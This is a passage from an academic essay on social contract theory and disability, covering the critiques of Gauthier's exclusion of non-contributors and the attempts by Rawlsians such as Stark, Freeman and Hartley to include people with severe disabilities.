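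A person's contribution also has to be counted net of the cost of including her. Gauthier considers such costs in a footnote to his opening chapter, where he says that old people have paid for their care by their earlier work and that the main problem is care for the handicapped. When the services they need cost more than anything they could produce, talk of enabling them to lead productive lives hides, in his view, an issue that nobody wants to face.

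### "Beyond the pale"

Gauthier openly concludes on page 268 that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities (whom he calls "handicapped and defective") "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He does not see this as a reason to give up the theory, because he thinks moral intuitions carry little weight against an account of morality based on rational choice.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* quotes Peter Vallentyne's explanation that these beings are excluded because they offer able-bodied adults no benefit "beyond what the latter can obtain unilaterally". The word "unilaterally" matters because animals are useful. A farmer can get milk from a cow and labour from a horse without the animal's agreement, much as Hume's masters could command their weak creatures.

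For disabled people, however, Gauthier's statement goes further than his argument. A man who was born deaf and repairs engines adds to the surplus like any other mechanic, and nobody can force skilled repairs out of him as easily as a farmer gets milk from a cow. The argument excludes only people whose inclusion would take more from the surplus than they add, and many people with congenital disabilities are not in that position. When a disability begins does not matter in itself either. Gauthier's point about the old suggests that someone who becomes disabled at fifty has already earned her care, but a person disabled at five has contributed as little as one disabled from birth.

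The unborn can neither help nor harm anyone now alive, although Gauthier argues elsewhere in the book that the overlap between generations gives the living some reason to save for their successors. Gauthier does not mention children in his sentence on page 268, but Vallentyne also counts them among the excluded.

Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than Gauthier sometimes suggests. He thinks it can justify equal moral standing for human persons, at least in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment. But to reach these conclusions, a contractarian has to allow for concern for others, which Gauthier deliberately kept out of the bargain.

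### Why the parties take no interest in one another

Gauthier assumes that the parties are "non-tuistic", meaning that each bargains without taking any interest in the others' interests. He assumes this partly so that morality binds people who lack affection, and partly to protect people who have a great deal of it.

Suppose a sister and brother have to divide the work of looking after their father. The sister loves him and cannot bear to see him neglected, while the brother does not much mind. If her love counts in the bargaining, she has more to lose if they fail to agree, so her brother can leave nearly all of the work to her. She may say she is content with this. Gauthier warns in *Morals by Agreement* (p. 11) that sociality "becomes a source of exploitation" when it leads people to accept practices that would burden them if they had no fellow-feeling. If the siblings bargain as though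 neither cared about the other's interests or their father's, she can ask what she gets in return for her work.

Some feminist philosophers have found non-tuism attractive. Susan Dimock defends it by arguing that most cultures train girls to put other people's well-being before their own, so a bargain that counted these preferences would reward the training. Donald Hubin objects that real people do care about others, and may therefore be unwilling to comply with a bargain that suits only people who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both arguments.

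Gauthier's assumption that bargainers set aside their affection for others greatly disadvantages those who cannot bargain for themselves. The parents of a severely disabled child would normally insist that any agreement protect the child, and others might accept this to secure the parents' cooperation. If the parents must bargain as though they did not care about the child, nobody represents the child's interests. The exclusion therefore comes partly from Gauthier's decision to leave affection out, not from mutual advantage alone.

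Carers may not gain as much as Gauthier hoped. In a bargain among people who take no interest in the child, looking after her adds nothing to the surplus. Her mother then enters the bargain with little time for work that the others value. Eva Kittay similarly complains that contractarians leave out dependents and tend to underestimate the needs of their carers. Non-tuism stops others from using the mother's love to drive down her share, but it gives them no reason to pay her for the care.

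A contractarian could allow affection for third parties while ignoring affection between the bargainers. This would let the mother speak for her child without letting the others exploit her concern for them. But they could still exploit her concern for the child, as the brother exploited his sister's concern for their father. It would also do nothing for a child whom nobody loved.

### What Gauthier changed in 2013

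In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), an essay looking back on the book, Gauthier gave up the idea that rational people are maximizers, constrained or not. He now thought that they should aim for a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection fails this test because both players would do better if both cooperated. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome instead of each looking for the best reply to what the others do. His later collection, *Rational Deliberation*, includes both papers and earlier ones that defend the maximizing view.

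This means Gauthier no longer has to show that a disposition to cooperate benefits people more than a disposition to cheat. Someone who cheats a partner who is willing to cooperate now acts irrationally, even if he gains by it. Critics of the earlier argument may reply that Gauthier has redefined rationality to get the answer he wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he did not mean to give the parties any motive beyond self-interest.

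Pareto-optimality does not determine who belongs in the agreement. When A and B have 5 units each and D has 1, the outcome is already optimal, because nobody can give D more without taking it from A or B. It would also be optimal for A and B to have 4 each and D 3, or for A to take D's only unit and leave her with nothing. If D counts at all, Pareto-optimality forbids A and B to throw away food that they cannot use and she could eat, but it never requires them to give up anything they want.

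To choose among optimal outcomes, Gauthier replaced minimax relative concession with a principle he called maximin proportionate gain. The parties measure each person's gain from cooperation as a proportion of what she would gain if she received all the benefits, and they choose the outcome in which the smallest proportion is as large as possible. For A and B alone, each again receives 5, a gain of 3 out of a possible 6.

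With D among the parties, the result depends on what counts as her possible gain. If it is the whole surplus of 6, the principle gives each of the three parties a third, and D ends up with 3. If only those who help produce the surplus may share in it, D has no possible gain and stays at 1. Whether the new principle includes her therefore depends on a decision about membership that has to come before applying it.

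Gauthier's essay is ambiguous about whether D is a party to the contract. He asks which terms people would choose together with their fellow humans if they could, and D is a fellow human. But he also describes the person to whom society must justify its demands as an autonomous cooperator, which D may not be. *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) argues that even the revised contract is less useful as a guide to real problems than Gauthier assumed. In D's case, the contract offers no guidance until someone decides whether she is a party, and Gauthier's revision gives self-interested cooperators no new reason to decide in her favour.

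## Does the exclusion refute the theory?

Gauthier knew that his theory left some people out and did not count this against it. Most of his critics think it shows that the theory is false, or that it is not a theory of morality at all. The two sides are partly addressing different audiences. Gauthier wanted to convince a sceptic who asks why he should be moral when it is not in his interest. An argument that starts from a moral claim, such as that all human beings have equal worth, begs the question against this sceptic, who has not accepted any moral claims, though it may still persuade everyone else. Gauthier would find it harder to dismiss a critic who showed that the theory fails at something he meant it to do.

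### Should rights depend on power?

Allen Buchanan attacked the exclusion in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), reprinted in part in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). Buchanan uses "justice as reciprocity" for the view that only those who can contribute to the cooperative surplus have a right to social resources. On this view, people's rights come from their strategic capacities, meaning their power to influence self-interested people by helping or harming them. Subject-centred theories instead base rights on a person's own characteristics, such as her needs. For example, a woman with a broken leg needs a doctor just as much if she has nothing to offer in return.

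Buchanan points out that if all rights, including the right not to be killed, depended on being able to contribute, people would violate no rights by shooting non-contributors to test bullets or slaughtering them for food. He distinguishes this view from the much weaker claim that people who take part in a joint venture need not share the proceeds with those who do not. Someone can think that a fishing crew need not share its catch with outsiders and still think that everyone has a right to enough food to live.

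Subject-centred theories can exclude people too. In a later article, *The Morality of Inclusion*, Buchanan (1993) counts utilitarianism as subject-centred and points out that a utilitarian might deny rights to people whose disabilities prevent them from adding to overall utility. A theory that bases rights on the capacity to reason would exclude people who lack it. But neither theory excludes anyone for being a weak bargainer.

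Nicholas Southwood's impartiality objection is more general. He argues that we have certain duties toward all human beings, whatever their powers, and that a theory which derives duties from each agent's own goals cannot explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious problem and Gauthier's proviso a doubtful solution. Even if nobody entered the bargain with gains from past domination, people would still differ in natural talent, and the more talented might come to dominate the rest.

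Southwood also objects that the theory gives a wrongdoer no reason to feel guilty, but at most a reason to be annoyed with himself for acting irrationally. One reply is that Gauthier's bargainers do have to take account of one another's concerns, but this doesn't apply to people outside the bargain. Robbing someone powerless is no mistake by the theory's standards, whereas cheating a useful partner is at least foolish.

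Brian Barry was more concerned with what the strong can demand. Lister explains in *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010) that Barry rejected justice as mutual advantage mainly because very powerful people can choose to dominate others instead of cooperating with them. A rule then has to offer them more than domination would, and such a rule may be deeply unjust. Suppose two families share a spring that yields ten buckets of water a day. The larger family could seize the spring but would lose the equivalent of one bucket a day by doing so. It will therefore accept no fewer than nine buckets, leaving the smaller family with one at most. A split of nine and a half buckets for the larger family and half a bucket for the smaller would leave both better off than fighting. Gauthier would forbid the larger family to gain a bargaining advantage from its power to seize the spring, but only if it wanted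 the smaller family as a willing partner.

Barry's alternative is justice as impartiality, which requires people to choose principles from a standpoint where bargaining power has no influence. Allan Gibbard replied that Barry had overlooked a position between impartiality and mutual advantage, in which people might commit themselves to treating well those who treat them well, as a matter of principle and not as a strategy. Barry answered that such people can still exclude anyone who has no benefits to give, because they only return what they receive. Lister tries to avoid this result by distinguishing people who are unwilling to contribute from those who are unable. Someone who could help but refuses fails to treat the others as equals, while someone who can't help because of a severe disability shows them no disrespect. This is a plausible account of reciprocity, but Gauthier can't use it,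 because it assumes that people value respect between equals for its own sake.

These criticisms all beg the question against a sceptic who doubts that he owes anything to anyone, because they assume that we have duties to everyone. But they carry a great deal of weight for readers who are not sceptics. Most people are more certain that it is wrong to shoot a helpless person to test a bullet than they are of any theory about why moral rules bind us.

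### Who decides what counts as contributing?

Buchanan argues, more originally, that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people choose to organise their cooperation. In his example, a person with a mild intellectual disability and dyslexia might be unable to take part in an economy that runs on written instructions and contracts, yet have no serious handicap in a hunter-gatherer society. Modern societies also bar people they class as incompetent from making contracts, buying or selling property and sometimes marrying. Buchanan thinks they do this partly to protect these people, but perhaps also because everyone else gains from a more complicated system that less capable participants would disrupt.

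Suppose a village has 100 people, of whom 80 can learn to read and 20 cannot. Without cooperation, each produces 2 units. The villagers now make their agreements aloud in front of witnesses. Everyone takes part, and each person gets 10 units. The 80 could switch to written agreements, which would let them trade with distant towns. The other 20 could not take part, and they are too few to maintain their own system.

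| System | Each reader gets | Each non-reader gets | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| Spoken agreements, everyone takes part | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written agreements, readers only | 15 | 2 | 1,240 |

Self-interested readers will switch. The 20 were full contributors the day before and now contribute nothing, although they have not changed. The readers gain 400 units in total and the 20 lose 160, so the readers could compensate the 20 in full and still have 13 units each. But the readers would gain nothing by doing so. The proviso does not require it either, because each of the 20 still has the 2 units she would have had if the readers had never existed.

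The threat to switch can hurt the non-readers even if nobody carries it out. If written agreements would give the readers only 11 units each, or 880 in total, while the whole village makes 1,000 by spoken agreement, the non-readers could persuade them to stay only by accepting at most 6 units each instead of 10. If the readers could make more than 12 units each on their own, no offer from the non-readers would be good enough.

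Buchanan concludes that when a society decides which skills people need to take part, it also decides whose interests count for more, and that this is a question of justice. He calls justice as reciprocity "radically incomplete" because it covers only what contributors owe one another within a given system. A contractarian could reply that the village example does show which system to adopt, the one that most benefits those who can manage without the others. Buchanan would think this unfair, but that is a moral objection, and the sceptic has not agreed that moral objections matter.

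Part of the argument does not depend on any moral claim. Contractarians cannot use the Contribution Requirement to pick out the parties before those parties choose a system, because nobody knows who contributes until there is a system. They have to compare all the possible systems and ask whether a given person could contribute under the one that is best for everyone else. This test is coherent, but a defender who applies it can no longer say that the excluded have nothing to offer, only that other people have found an arrangement in which they do better without the excluded.

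The argument also applies beyond disability. Writing in 1993 as socialist states broke up, Buchanan asked whether a rich region may leave a poor one behind, or exclude it from a new economy, because the rich do better alone. The people left out may be healthy and hard-working. He grants that those who end a long period of cooperation may owe the others notice or compensation. This would help the non-readers living in the village at the time of the change, but not a child born later who will never learn to read.

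In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, David Schmidtz (2012) defends reciprocity against Buchanan's charge that it gives us no way even to recognise "morally arbitrary exclusion from the class of subjects of justice". He argues that institutions are not the only source of fair treatment, and that people must trust one another for much of what they are due. But he agrees that it would be odd for a theory to leave out the institutions within which people exchange favours. The village suggests he was right to concede this, because kind neighbours could read letters aloud to the 20 but could not by themselves give them the power to make a contract.

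Schmidtz can make the concession without undermining his theory because he regards reciprocity as only one element of justice. Schmidtz (2012), in *Varieties of Reciprocity*, explains that reciprocity in its standard form is about how to respond to people who have done us a favour. It gives no guidance about people who never could, so we need another principle for them, and Gauthier's theory doesn't have one.

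### Who makes the rules, and for whom?

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories confuse the question of who makes the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. As the Australian Book Review's review explains, these theories have traditionally assumed that the parties to the contract are also the subjects of justice. In ordinary life the two groups often differ. A school board, for example, makes rules for pupils who have no seat on it, and part of its job is to protect them. So a person's inability to bargain doesn't imply that the bargainers may ignore her.

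This is a good criticism of anyone who simply assumes that the two groups are the same, but Gauthier derives this from his premise that people accept limits only when they gain by doing so. Nussbaum would have to show that people can have another reason to make rules for those who cannot bargain, and she thinks they do.

In her earlier lectures, *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2003) describes two people whom contract theories would consider only after the main institutions were in place. Sesha Kittay is in her late twenties and will never walk, talk or read. She loves music and hugs her parents, and she needs other people to feed, wash and dress her. Jamie Bérubé is a three-year-old boy with Down syndrome who will probably be able to hold a job one day. Gauthier's theory might include Jamie, depending on what he contributes and what his care costs, but would almost certainly exclude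 Sesha.

Nussbaum proposes judging a society by its members' capabilities, meaning what each of them is actually able to do and be. Her list includes being healthy, moving about safely, having emotional attachments, playing, and having some control over one's surroundings. She thinks a just society would bring everyone up to an adequate level of each. This approach takes account of differences that incomes do not show, since a man who uses a wheelchair may need more money than his neighbour to get to the same workplace. She thinks a just society would also support carers, who are mostly women and often work unpaid.

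Nussbaum's approach needs strong assumptions. She starts from the dignity of the person, whom she sees as a social animal with needs and not mainly as a reasoner. Her theory therefore requires people to be willing to cooperate for the sake of justice as well as for their own advantage. Chambers writes, in a review that shares the title of Nussbaum's book, *Frontiers of Justice*, that she tests her theory against intuitive moral judgments and assumes that groups with different outlooks can agree on an intuitive idea of justice. Gauthier set out to do without these assumptions, so Nussbaum's theory does not answer his sceptic, and she does not claim that it does.

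One of Nussbaum's arguments might still persuade him. She stresses that nearly everyone depends on others at some point, since people need care as children, after operations, during mental illness and in old age. She cites a US government estimate from 1998 that nearly one household in four was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty. A self-interested man who expects to grow old has a reason to want rules that protect helpless old people. But he can limit those rules to people who have worked, which would protect him but not Sesha. Gauthier sets this limit when he says that the old have already paid for their care.

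### Agreements to exclude

Carole Pateman and Charles Mills use the idea of a contract against its defenders. In *The Sexual Contract*, Pateman argues that men have implicitly agreed to keep power over women. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills argues that white people have similarly agreed, sometimes explicitly, to maintain white supremacy. Pateman later applied the idea to settlers who took land from native peoples. These contracts are agreements among real people, and Pateman and Mills use them to explain and condemn oppression, not to justify it.

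The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the terms that both writers find in such agreements. The parties value the lives of their own group more highly, deprive the other group of effective political power and come to see themselves as intellectually superior. If it could be rational to make one, mutual-advantage contractarianism would seem to justify racism and sexism.

Contractarians reply that excluding women and non-white people is not rational, because they can give and return benefits, so everyone could gain by including them. Gauthier also warned against the vanity of someone who thinks herself so superior that she can safely ignore other people's interests. People who profit from an exclusion are poor judges of what the excluded could contribute, and a prudent contractarian would allow for this.

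The reply shows that there are gains to share, but not that the powerful would get more by sharing them. Suppose that a ruling group takes 8 of the 10 units its subjects produce and spends 1 on keeping them down, which leaves it 7. Free subjects would work better and produce 14. If the two groups split this equally, the subjects would gain 5 units and the rulers would gain nothing. The rulers would have a reason to free their subjects only if they got more than 7, so the subjects would have to give up more than half of what they produced in exchange for freedom. Gauthier's proviso would not help the subjects, because it binds only people who need willing partners.

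This problem is close to one that Thomas Christiano raised in a then-unpublished paper. Buchanan (1993) reports his argument that views like those of Hobbes and Gauthier cannot meet their own test of justification. The example of the rulers suggests how such an argument might go. On these views a rule binds a person only if he gains by it. A ruler who benefits from coercion does not gain by the rules that people would choose if nobody had coerced anyone. If those rules bind him anyway, a person can have duties from which he does not gain, and the reason for excluding the powerless disappears. If they do not bind him, the theory gives no grounds for objecting to a successful tyrant.

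The argument makes no moral assumption, so it does not beg the question against the sceptic. But Gauthier can accept the second alternative without contradicting himself, and he largely does in his remarks on coercion among unequals. Mills takes the other course. He thinks contract theory can be useful if theorists begin with existing injustice and ask how to end it, but he assumes from the start that people are moral equals, which makes his theory contractualist.

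### Do moral intuitions count against the theory?

On page 269 of *Morals by Agreement*, just after admitting who falls outside his morality, Gauthier asks what weight a reader's offended moral intuitions can have if morality belongs to the theory of rational choice. His point is that people may have picked up their intuitions from religion or upbringing, and that a strong feeling does not show that we have a reason to act on it. In the opening chapter, part of which Farrelly also reprints, he allows that we may condemn all coercion, including coercion of the weak, but says that outside relations of mutual benefit our condemnation has no basis in a rational morality.

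This is a fair reply to critics who offer only an intuition, and it would be odd to abandon a theory that is meant to start from non-moral premises whenever its results are unwelcome. But Gauthier himself relies on ordinary moral ideas to show that his subject is morality. He claims that his rule for dividing the surplus captures fairness and impartiality, and can therefore serve as the basis of justice. He can make this claim only if we already have some idea of what fairness is. Most people's idea of it includes not taking advantage of the helpless, and he has not explained why this part should not count when the rest does.

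Gauthier might answer that he needs only the notion of an impartial constraint on self-interest, and that his rules are impartial among the people they cover. The dispute is then partly about how to use the words "morality" and "justice". A sceptic could accept the critics' use of those words and still ask whether he has any reason to help the powerless.

Gauthier cannot give up the word "morality" so easily, because he set out to defend morality against this sceptic. Suppose the sceptic doubts that he should keep his promises to business partners or leave a helpless stranger unharmed. Gauthier tries to answer the first doubt and concedes the second. A critic can point this out without assuming that the sceptic has a duty to the stranger, since she only compares Gauthier's result with his aim. Gauthier can reply that a partial defence is better than none, and he says in his opening chapter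 that no other account derives morality from non-moral premises. But his defence leaves out the duties that the strong are most tempted to neglect.

Other contractarians accept the exclusion. Jan Narveson, a libertarian, bases morality in *The Libertarian Idea* (1988) on the fear of attack and the hope of gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that contractarians arrive at libertarianism when they treat the fear of attack as the main motive. Such a morality mainly bans aggression, so even the strong have no right to be fed by others when they are hungry, and the powerless are no worse off than they are in this way. But the powerless do lose the protection against attack that everyone else has, because nobody has anything to fear from them.

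Eggers reports that the German philosopher Peter Stemmer follows the argument even further, leaving animals, seriously disabled people and future generations without protection and giving children only some. Stemmer reasons that all adults share only one interest in children, which is having a next generation to take over their duties. He thinks this would support some rules about how to treat children, but not a general ban on hurting or killing them. Eggers objects that rules can also protect what only some of the parties care about, if they offer the others something in return.

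Narveson and Stemmer are consistent, and repeating a conclusion they already accept does not refute them. However, Eggers thinks contractarians must decide whether they mainly want the most straightforward philosophical justification of morality or agreed solutions to practical moral problems. Stemmer's theory would give little help to a hospital committee deciding how to treat a severely disabled baby, because hardly anyone on the committee would accept its answer.

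### Does the theory cover only part of morality?

A contractarian who dislikes this result could claim less for the theory, as Sugden does when he defends Hume. Mutual advantage would then explain only some duties, and something else would explain why we should help the powerless. Buchanan's argument is compatible with this narrower theory, since he objects only to the claim that contribution is the sole source of rights.

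Lister argues that our duties not to kill or torture, and to save someone from starving or drowning when this requires little sacrifice, do not depend on whether she would do the same for us. A life or terrible suffering is at stake, whatever our relationship with her. But he thinks the duty to share the benefits of cooperation fairly does depend on whether others who can reciprocate will do so, because its purpose is to establish a relationship between equals.

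The difficulty is that the two parts of morality compete for the same resources. In the earlier example of Gauthier's rule, A and B produce enough together to have 5 units each, while D has 1 unit and needs 3 to survive. If A and B are first entitled to their 5 units, D needs a gift, and a tax to support her takes what is theirs. If the duty to keep D alive comes first, A and B are entitled to only 4 units each, and the tax takes nothing that belongs to them.

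Mutual advantage cannot settle which duty comes first, because A and B do better if their own claims come first. Anyone who puts D's survival first must accept that people can have a duty from which they gain nothing. That belief is reasonable, and it removes the worst of the exclusion. But Gauthier denies it when he says that morality has no place outside mutual benefit. The more modest contractarian who accepts it cannot appeal to A's own interests to explain why A should give up a unit for D.

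## Does Rawls's theory escape the objection?

The American philosopher John Rawls gives A a reason to support D that does not depend on what D can do for A. He asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. They could not favour A over D, because they might turn out to be either. But Rawls assumes that everyone in the society can cooperate over a whole life. His theory therefore protects people with little bargaining power much better than Gauthier's does, but leaves it unclear what society owes to people with the most severe disabilities.

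### How the veil of ignorance removes threats

If two neighbours bargain over a spring like the one in the previous section, the stronger can demand nine of its ten daily buckets, because she could otherwise seize the spring. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* quotes Rawls's verdict on such bargains: "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". In his view, her strength is a matter of luck, and her ability to frighten her neighbour gives her no claim to the neighbour's water.

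Rawls removes threats based on superior strength by imagining an "original position" in which representatives choose the principles of justice. A veil of ignorance prevents them from knowing certain facts about the people they represent, including their class, social status and natural abilities (*A Theory of Justice*, 1971). A stronger person's representative cannot use that strength to threaten anyone, because she does not know that her client is stronger.

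Rawls thinks that representatives who know so little would guard against the worst position. They would prefer five buckets each to a split of nine and one. But if giving one neighbour extra water to repair the spring would raise its yield to thirteen buckets, they would prefer a split of seven and six to five each, because even the smaller share would be larger than before. These preferences follow the difference principle, which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged.

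### Whom Rawls sets aside

*A Theory of Justice* describes society as "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage", and Rawls's main question is how to divide what it produces among those who take part. He therefore assumes that all citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". Children and retired people meet this condition, since they will cooperate or already have. Rawls sets aside people whose permanent disabilities prevent them from cooperating in the usual sense, and people with unusual and costly medical needs.

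The assumption limits what the veil hides. Stark (2007) explains in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* that the representatives do not know anyone's race, sex or talents, but do know that everyone they represent can cooperate. If a third neighbour lived by the spring and could never carry a bucket, nobody would represent her, so the others would not have to guard against being in her position. The "least advantaged" person in the difference principle would be the poorer of the two who can work.

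Rawls has a second test, which concerns a person's mental capacities rather than what they can produce. He bases equal citizenship on two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what makes life good. Beaudry's *Disability and Contractual Expectations* quotes Rawls's remark that those able to "give justice are owed justice".

The two tests can give different results. A man with a severe spinal injury may understand justice and still be unable to cooperate in Rawls's sense. Stark points out that Rawls owes this man a justification for the rules he must live under, yet gives him no representative when they are chosen.

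Rawls did not conclude that people who fail these tests are owed nothing. In *A Theory of Justice* he said that having the moral powers is enough to be owed justice, without saying that it is necessary. He also thought that withholding justice from those who lack these powers would put just institutions at risk. He later called it obvious that we have a duty toward all human beings "however severely handicapped", but as Stark notes, he did not say whether this is a duty of justice. He left open whether the theory could be extended and how serious a fault it would be if it could not.

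### Nussbaum's charge

Nussbaum thinks the fault is serious because Rawls combines two ideas that do not fit together. He takes from Kant the idea that persons are equals whose claims do not depend on their usefulness, and from the older contract tradition the idea that people form a society for mutual benefit. Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, describes a similar tension between Rawls's Kantian view of persons and his acceptance of Hume's claim that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability.

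Nussbaum thinks the mutual-advantage idea excludes people who need more than they produce, and the Kantian idea excludes people who cannot reason about principles. If Rawls dropped the first idea, the second would still exclude some people with severe cognitive disabilities.

She also denies that Rawls can safely leave disability until later. Postponing it would be safe if he could add it afterwards without changing the rest of the theory. But Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their income and wealth, which works only if people need roughly the same things. If the theory had included people with unusual needs from the beginning, he would have needed a different measure. According to Lister, Nussbaum accepts that including disability might mean replacing the difference principle with an "ample social minimum".

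Rawls had a reason for postponing the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that giving strict priority to the worst off could require a society to spend nearly everything on medical procedures that barely keep a few people alive. Rawls replied by assuming that nobody has such needs. This supports Nussbaum's charge, since the difference principle is then plausible partly because Rawls left out the people who would make it hardest to apply. But Arrow's problem remains if they are included, so anyone who drops the assumption has to say what limits there are on these people's claims.

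Suppose Clara is thirty and has had a profound intellectual disability since birth. She understands few words or gestures, but her face and movements show when she is pleased, frightened or uncomfortable. She needs someone with her day and night, and will never work, vote or understand a principle of justice. Rawls assumes that citizens are fully cooperating members of society, which excludes her, and she also lacks the moral powers.

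### Can a later stage include her?

Rawls imagines people designing a society in four stages. They choose general principles in the original position, then write a constitution, pass laws and apply them to particular cases. Stark, who uses "contractarian" broadly enough to cover Rawls, would include Clara at the second stage. Stark keeps the assumption that everyone cooperates fully in the original position and drops it at the constitutional stage. The delegates must then consider that they might be unable to cooperate, so they guarantee a social minimum to protect themselves.

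This minimum would cover Clara's food, clothing, housing and transport. Her claim to it rests on need, and trustees represent her at the convention. Stark leaves health care aside, as Rawls does when he discusses basic needs.

Stark has two reasons for not including Clara sooner. She thinks people who help produce something have a claim to part of it that others lack, and that the difference principle would ignore this claim if it covered everyone. Keeping Clara outside the principle also avoids Arrow's problem, because then her needs cannot take strict priority over everyone else's.

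But the difference principle still limits what Clara can receive. Taxes may rise only as long as they improve the prospects of the least advantaged workers. In these invented figures, a worker's prospects include the value of public services:

| Tax rate | Prospects of the lowest-paid workers | Public funds raised |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 100 |
| 30% | 20 | 140 |
| 40% | 17 | 160 |

The government must choose a rate of 30 per cent, although 40 per cent would raise another 20 units that could pay for care. It must then divide the 140 units among schools, defence, pensions and people like Clara. The difference principle gives it no reason to spend anything on Clara, because the money could instead pay for services that the lowest-paid workers use. Her protection therefore depends on the constitutional guarantee, and Stark says only that this guarantee should be as high as the difference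 principle allows.

Lim, in *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice*, argues that the guarantee needs a standard of adequacy. For other citizens, Rawls counts support as adequate if it enables them to use their rights, cooperate and pursue their own view of a good life. Clara will never cooperate or have such a view, so we can't use this standard to judge whether she has received enough. Lim doubts that people with different moral and religious views could agree on another. Leaving the matter to guardians does not help, since some might demand enormously expensive treatment and others might keep their wards in cages.

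This is a gap in Stark's proposal, but Lim may be asking for more agreement than the proposal needs. People disagree deeply about how long to treat someone in a persistent vegetative state, but far fewer disagree about whether Clara should be fed, kept out of pain and allowed out of a cage. A constitution could guarantee these protections and leave the harder medical decisions to later laws.

Elizabeth Edenberg and Marilyn Friedman object that Stark makes people like Clara second-class citizens, because others choose the main principles before anyone considers such people. They add that nobody can justify principles to someone who cannot understand them. In *Respecting Human Dignity*, Stark treats justification and justice as separate commitments. Liberals owe a justification to rational agents, but they also owe justice to people who are not. Clara can therefore have a claim to support even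 though nobody can explain it to her.

Stark answers the complaint about timing by pointing out that nobody can decide how to divide a surplus before knowing roughly how large it will be. She also follows Rawls in treating the first principles as provisional. If an economy governed by the difference principle produced too little to care for disabled people, the principle might have to change. This is a good answer to the worry that Clara might receive too little. But if her needs can overturn the principles chosen in the original position, it is less clear why she should have no representatives there.

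### Insurance and the duty to aid

Samuel Freeman, another defender of Rawls, denies that the theory is about mutual advantage in Gauthier's sense. As Lister explains, Freeman points out that the representatives' self-interest is part of a thought experiment and does not describe the motives of the citizens who use it. Freeman also says that Rawls always measured mutual benefit from a fair starting point. These replies explain why the stronger neighbour gets nothing for her threats, but not what Clara should get.

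For this, Freeman turns to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of hypothetical insurance. The government asks how much disability insurance people would buy if they all faced the same risk, then taxes them accordingly. Suppose one person in a thousand will need care costing 40,000 units a year. If people would insure against the full cost, each would pay 40 units a year. Clara would be owed the care this policy covers, because people would have bought the policy before knowing who would need it.

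Clara was disabled from birth, so she could never have bought insurance. The scheme includes her only if the imagined buyers think they might be her, but Rawls's representatives know they are not. Freeman avoids a direct contradiction by introducing insurance when legislators make laws, after the basic principles are in place. But it is still uncertain how much cover the buyers would choose. They might insure generously against an accident that would interrupt their plans, but spend much less on insuring against a life in which they would never have made any plans.

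Jonathan Quong relies instead on a natural duty to help people in distress. If helping them takes many people, a state may tax them all so that each does her part. Clara would then be owed help for much the same reason as a drowning stranger.

Lister objects that Quong's argument gives severely disabled people no claim to social resources apart from this duty, and that adding the duty later seems ad hoc. Rawls's theory does include natural duties that hold outside cooperative arrangements. But on Lister's reading, Rawls thought these duties hold between equal moral persons, meaning those with the two moral powers, which Clara lacks. Quong therefore needs a duty owed to anyone who can suffer. Such a duty is plausible, but it does not follow from Rawls's idea of fair cooperation.

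### What if the veil hid disability too?

Henry Richardson's approach is more direct. According to Lim, Richardson drops the assumption of full cooperation in the original position itself, so the representatives must consider everyone's needs before choosing any principles. Like everyone else, Clara would be owed whatever these principles gave her because her representative had helped to choose them.

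Stark thinks the representatives would still choose the difference principle, with bad results. Suppose a treatment would make Clara slightly more comfortable at a cost of 1,000 units to each of 100,000 workers. If the workers remained better off than Clara, the principle would require them to pay. They would also have to pay for each further treatment, however small the benefit, until the money ran out or they were as badly off as she was.

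Lim answers that the representatives would not choose the same principle once they knew it covered people like Clara. They could foresee this result as well as Stark can, and if they thought contribution mattered, they would look for a principle that took account of it. They might guarantee everyone a decent minimum and apply the difference principle only to what was left. Richardson's approach could then give Clara much the same support as Stark's, but her minimum would be set first and the workers' shares would come from what remained.

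Whether Rawls can accept this depends on why the veil hides some facts. Beaudry explains that it hides facts that should make no moral difference to people's shares, such as race or religion, and Rawls thinks the ability to cooperate does make a difference. But Rawls also says natural talents are undeserved. As the political theorist Brian Barry points out, a severe disability seems a perfect example of the undeserved bad luck that Rawls did not want to turn into a social disadvantage. It is hard to see why the veil should hide the difference between a talented surgeon and an unskilled labourer but not the difference between the labourer and Clara.

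Beaudry suspects that all these extensions depend on a concern for people like Clara that comes from outside the contract. He says Rawls's framework allows Stark's appeal to need but does not justify it. The same is true of Richardson's wider veil, since someone has to decide that Clara counts before giving her a representative. That dependence would defeat Gauthier's project of deriving morality from self-interest. It does less damage to Rawls, who openly builds moral convictions into the original position and could add this one. But the contract would then only help us work out how much we owe Clara, without explaining why we owe her anything.

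### Does Clara cooperate after all?

Christie Hartley keeps Rawls's link between justice and cooperation but defines cooperation more broadly. Lim reports that she counts housework, voting and taking part in relationships as well as paid work. Her minimum requirement is a "capacity for engagement", the ability to recognise others as responsive, living beings and to communicate this to them. If Clara turns toward her father's voice and smiles when he answers, she probably meets it. She would then be owed justice as a member of the cooperating society, without needing a separate rule for people outside it.

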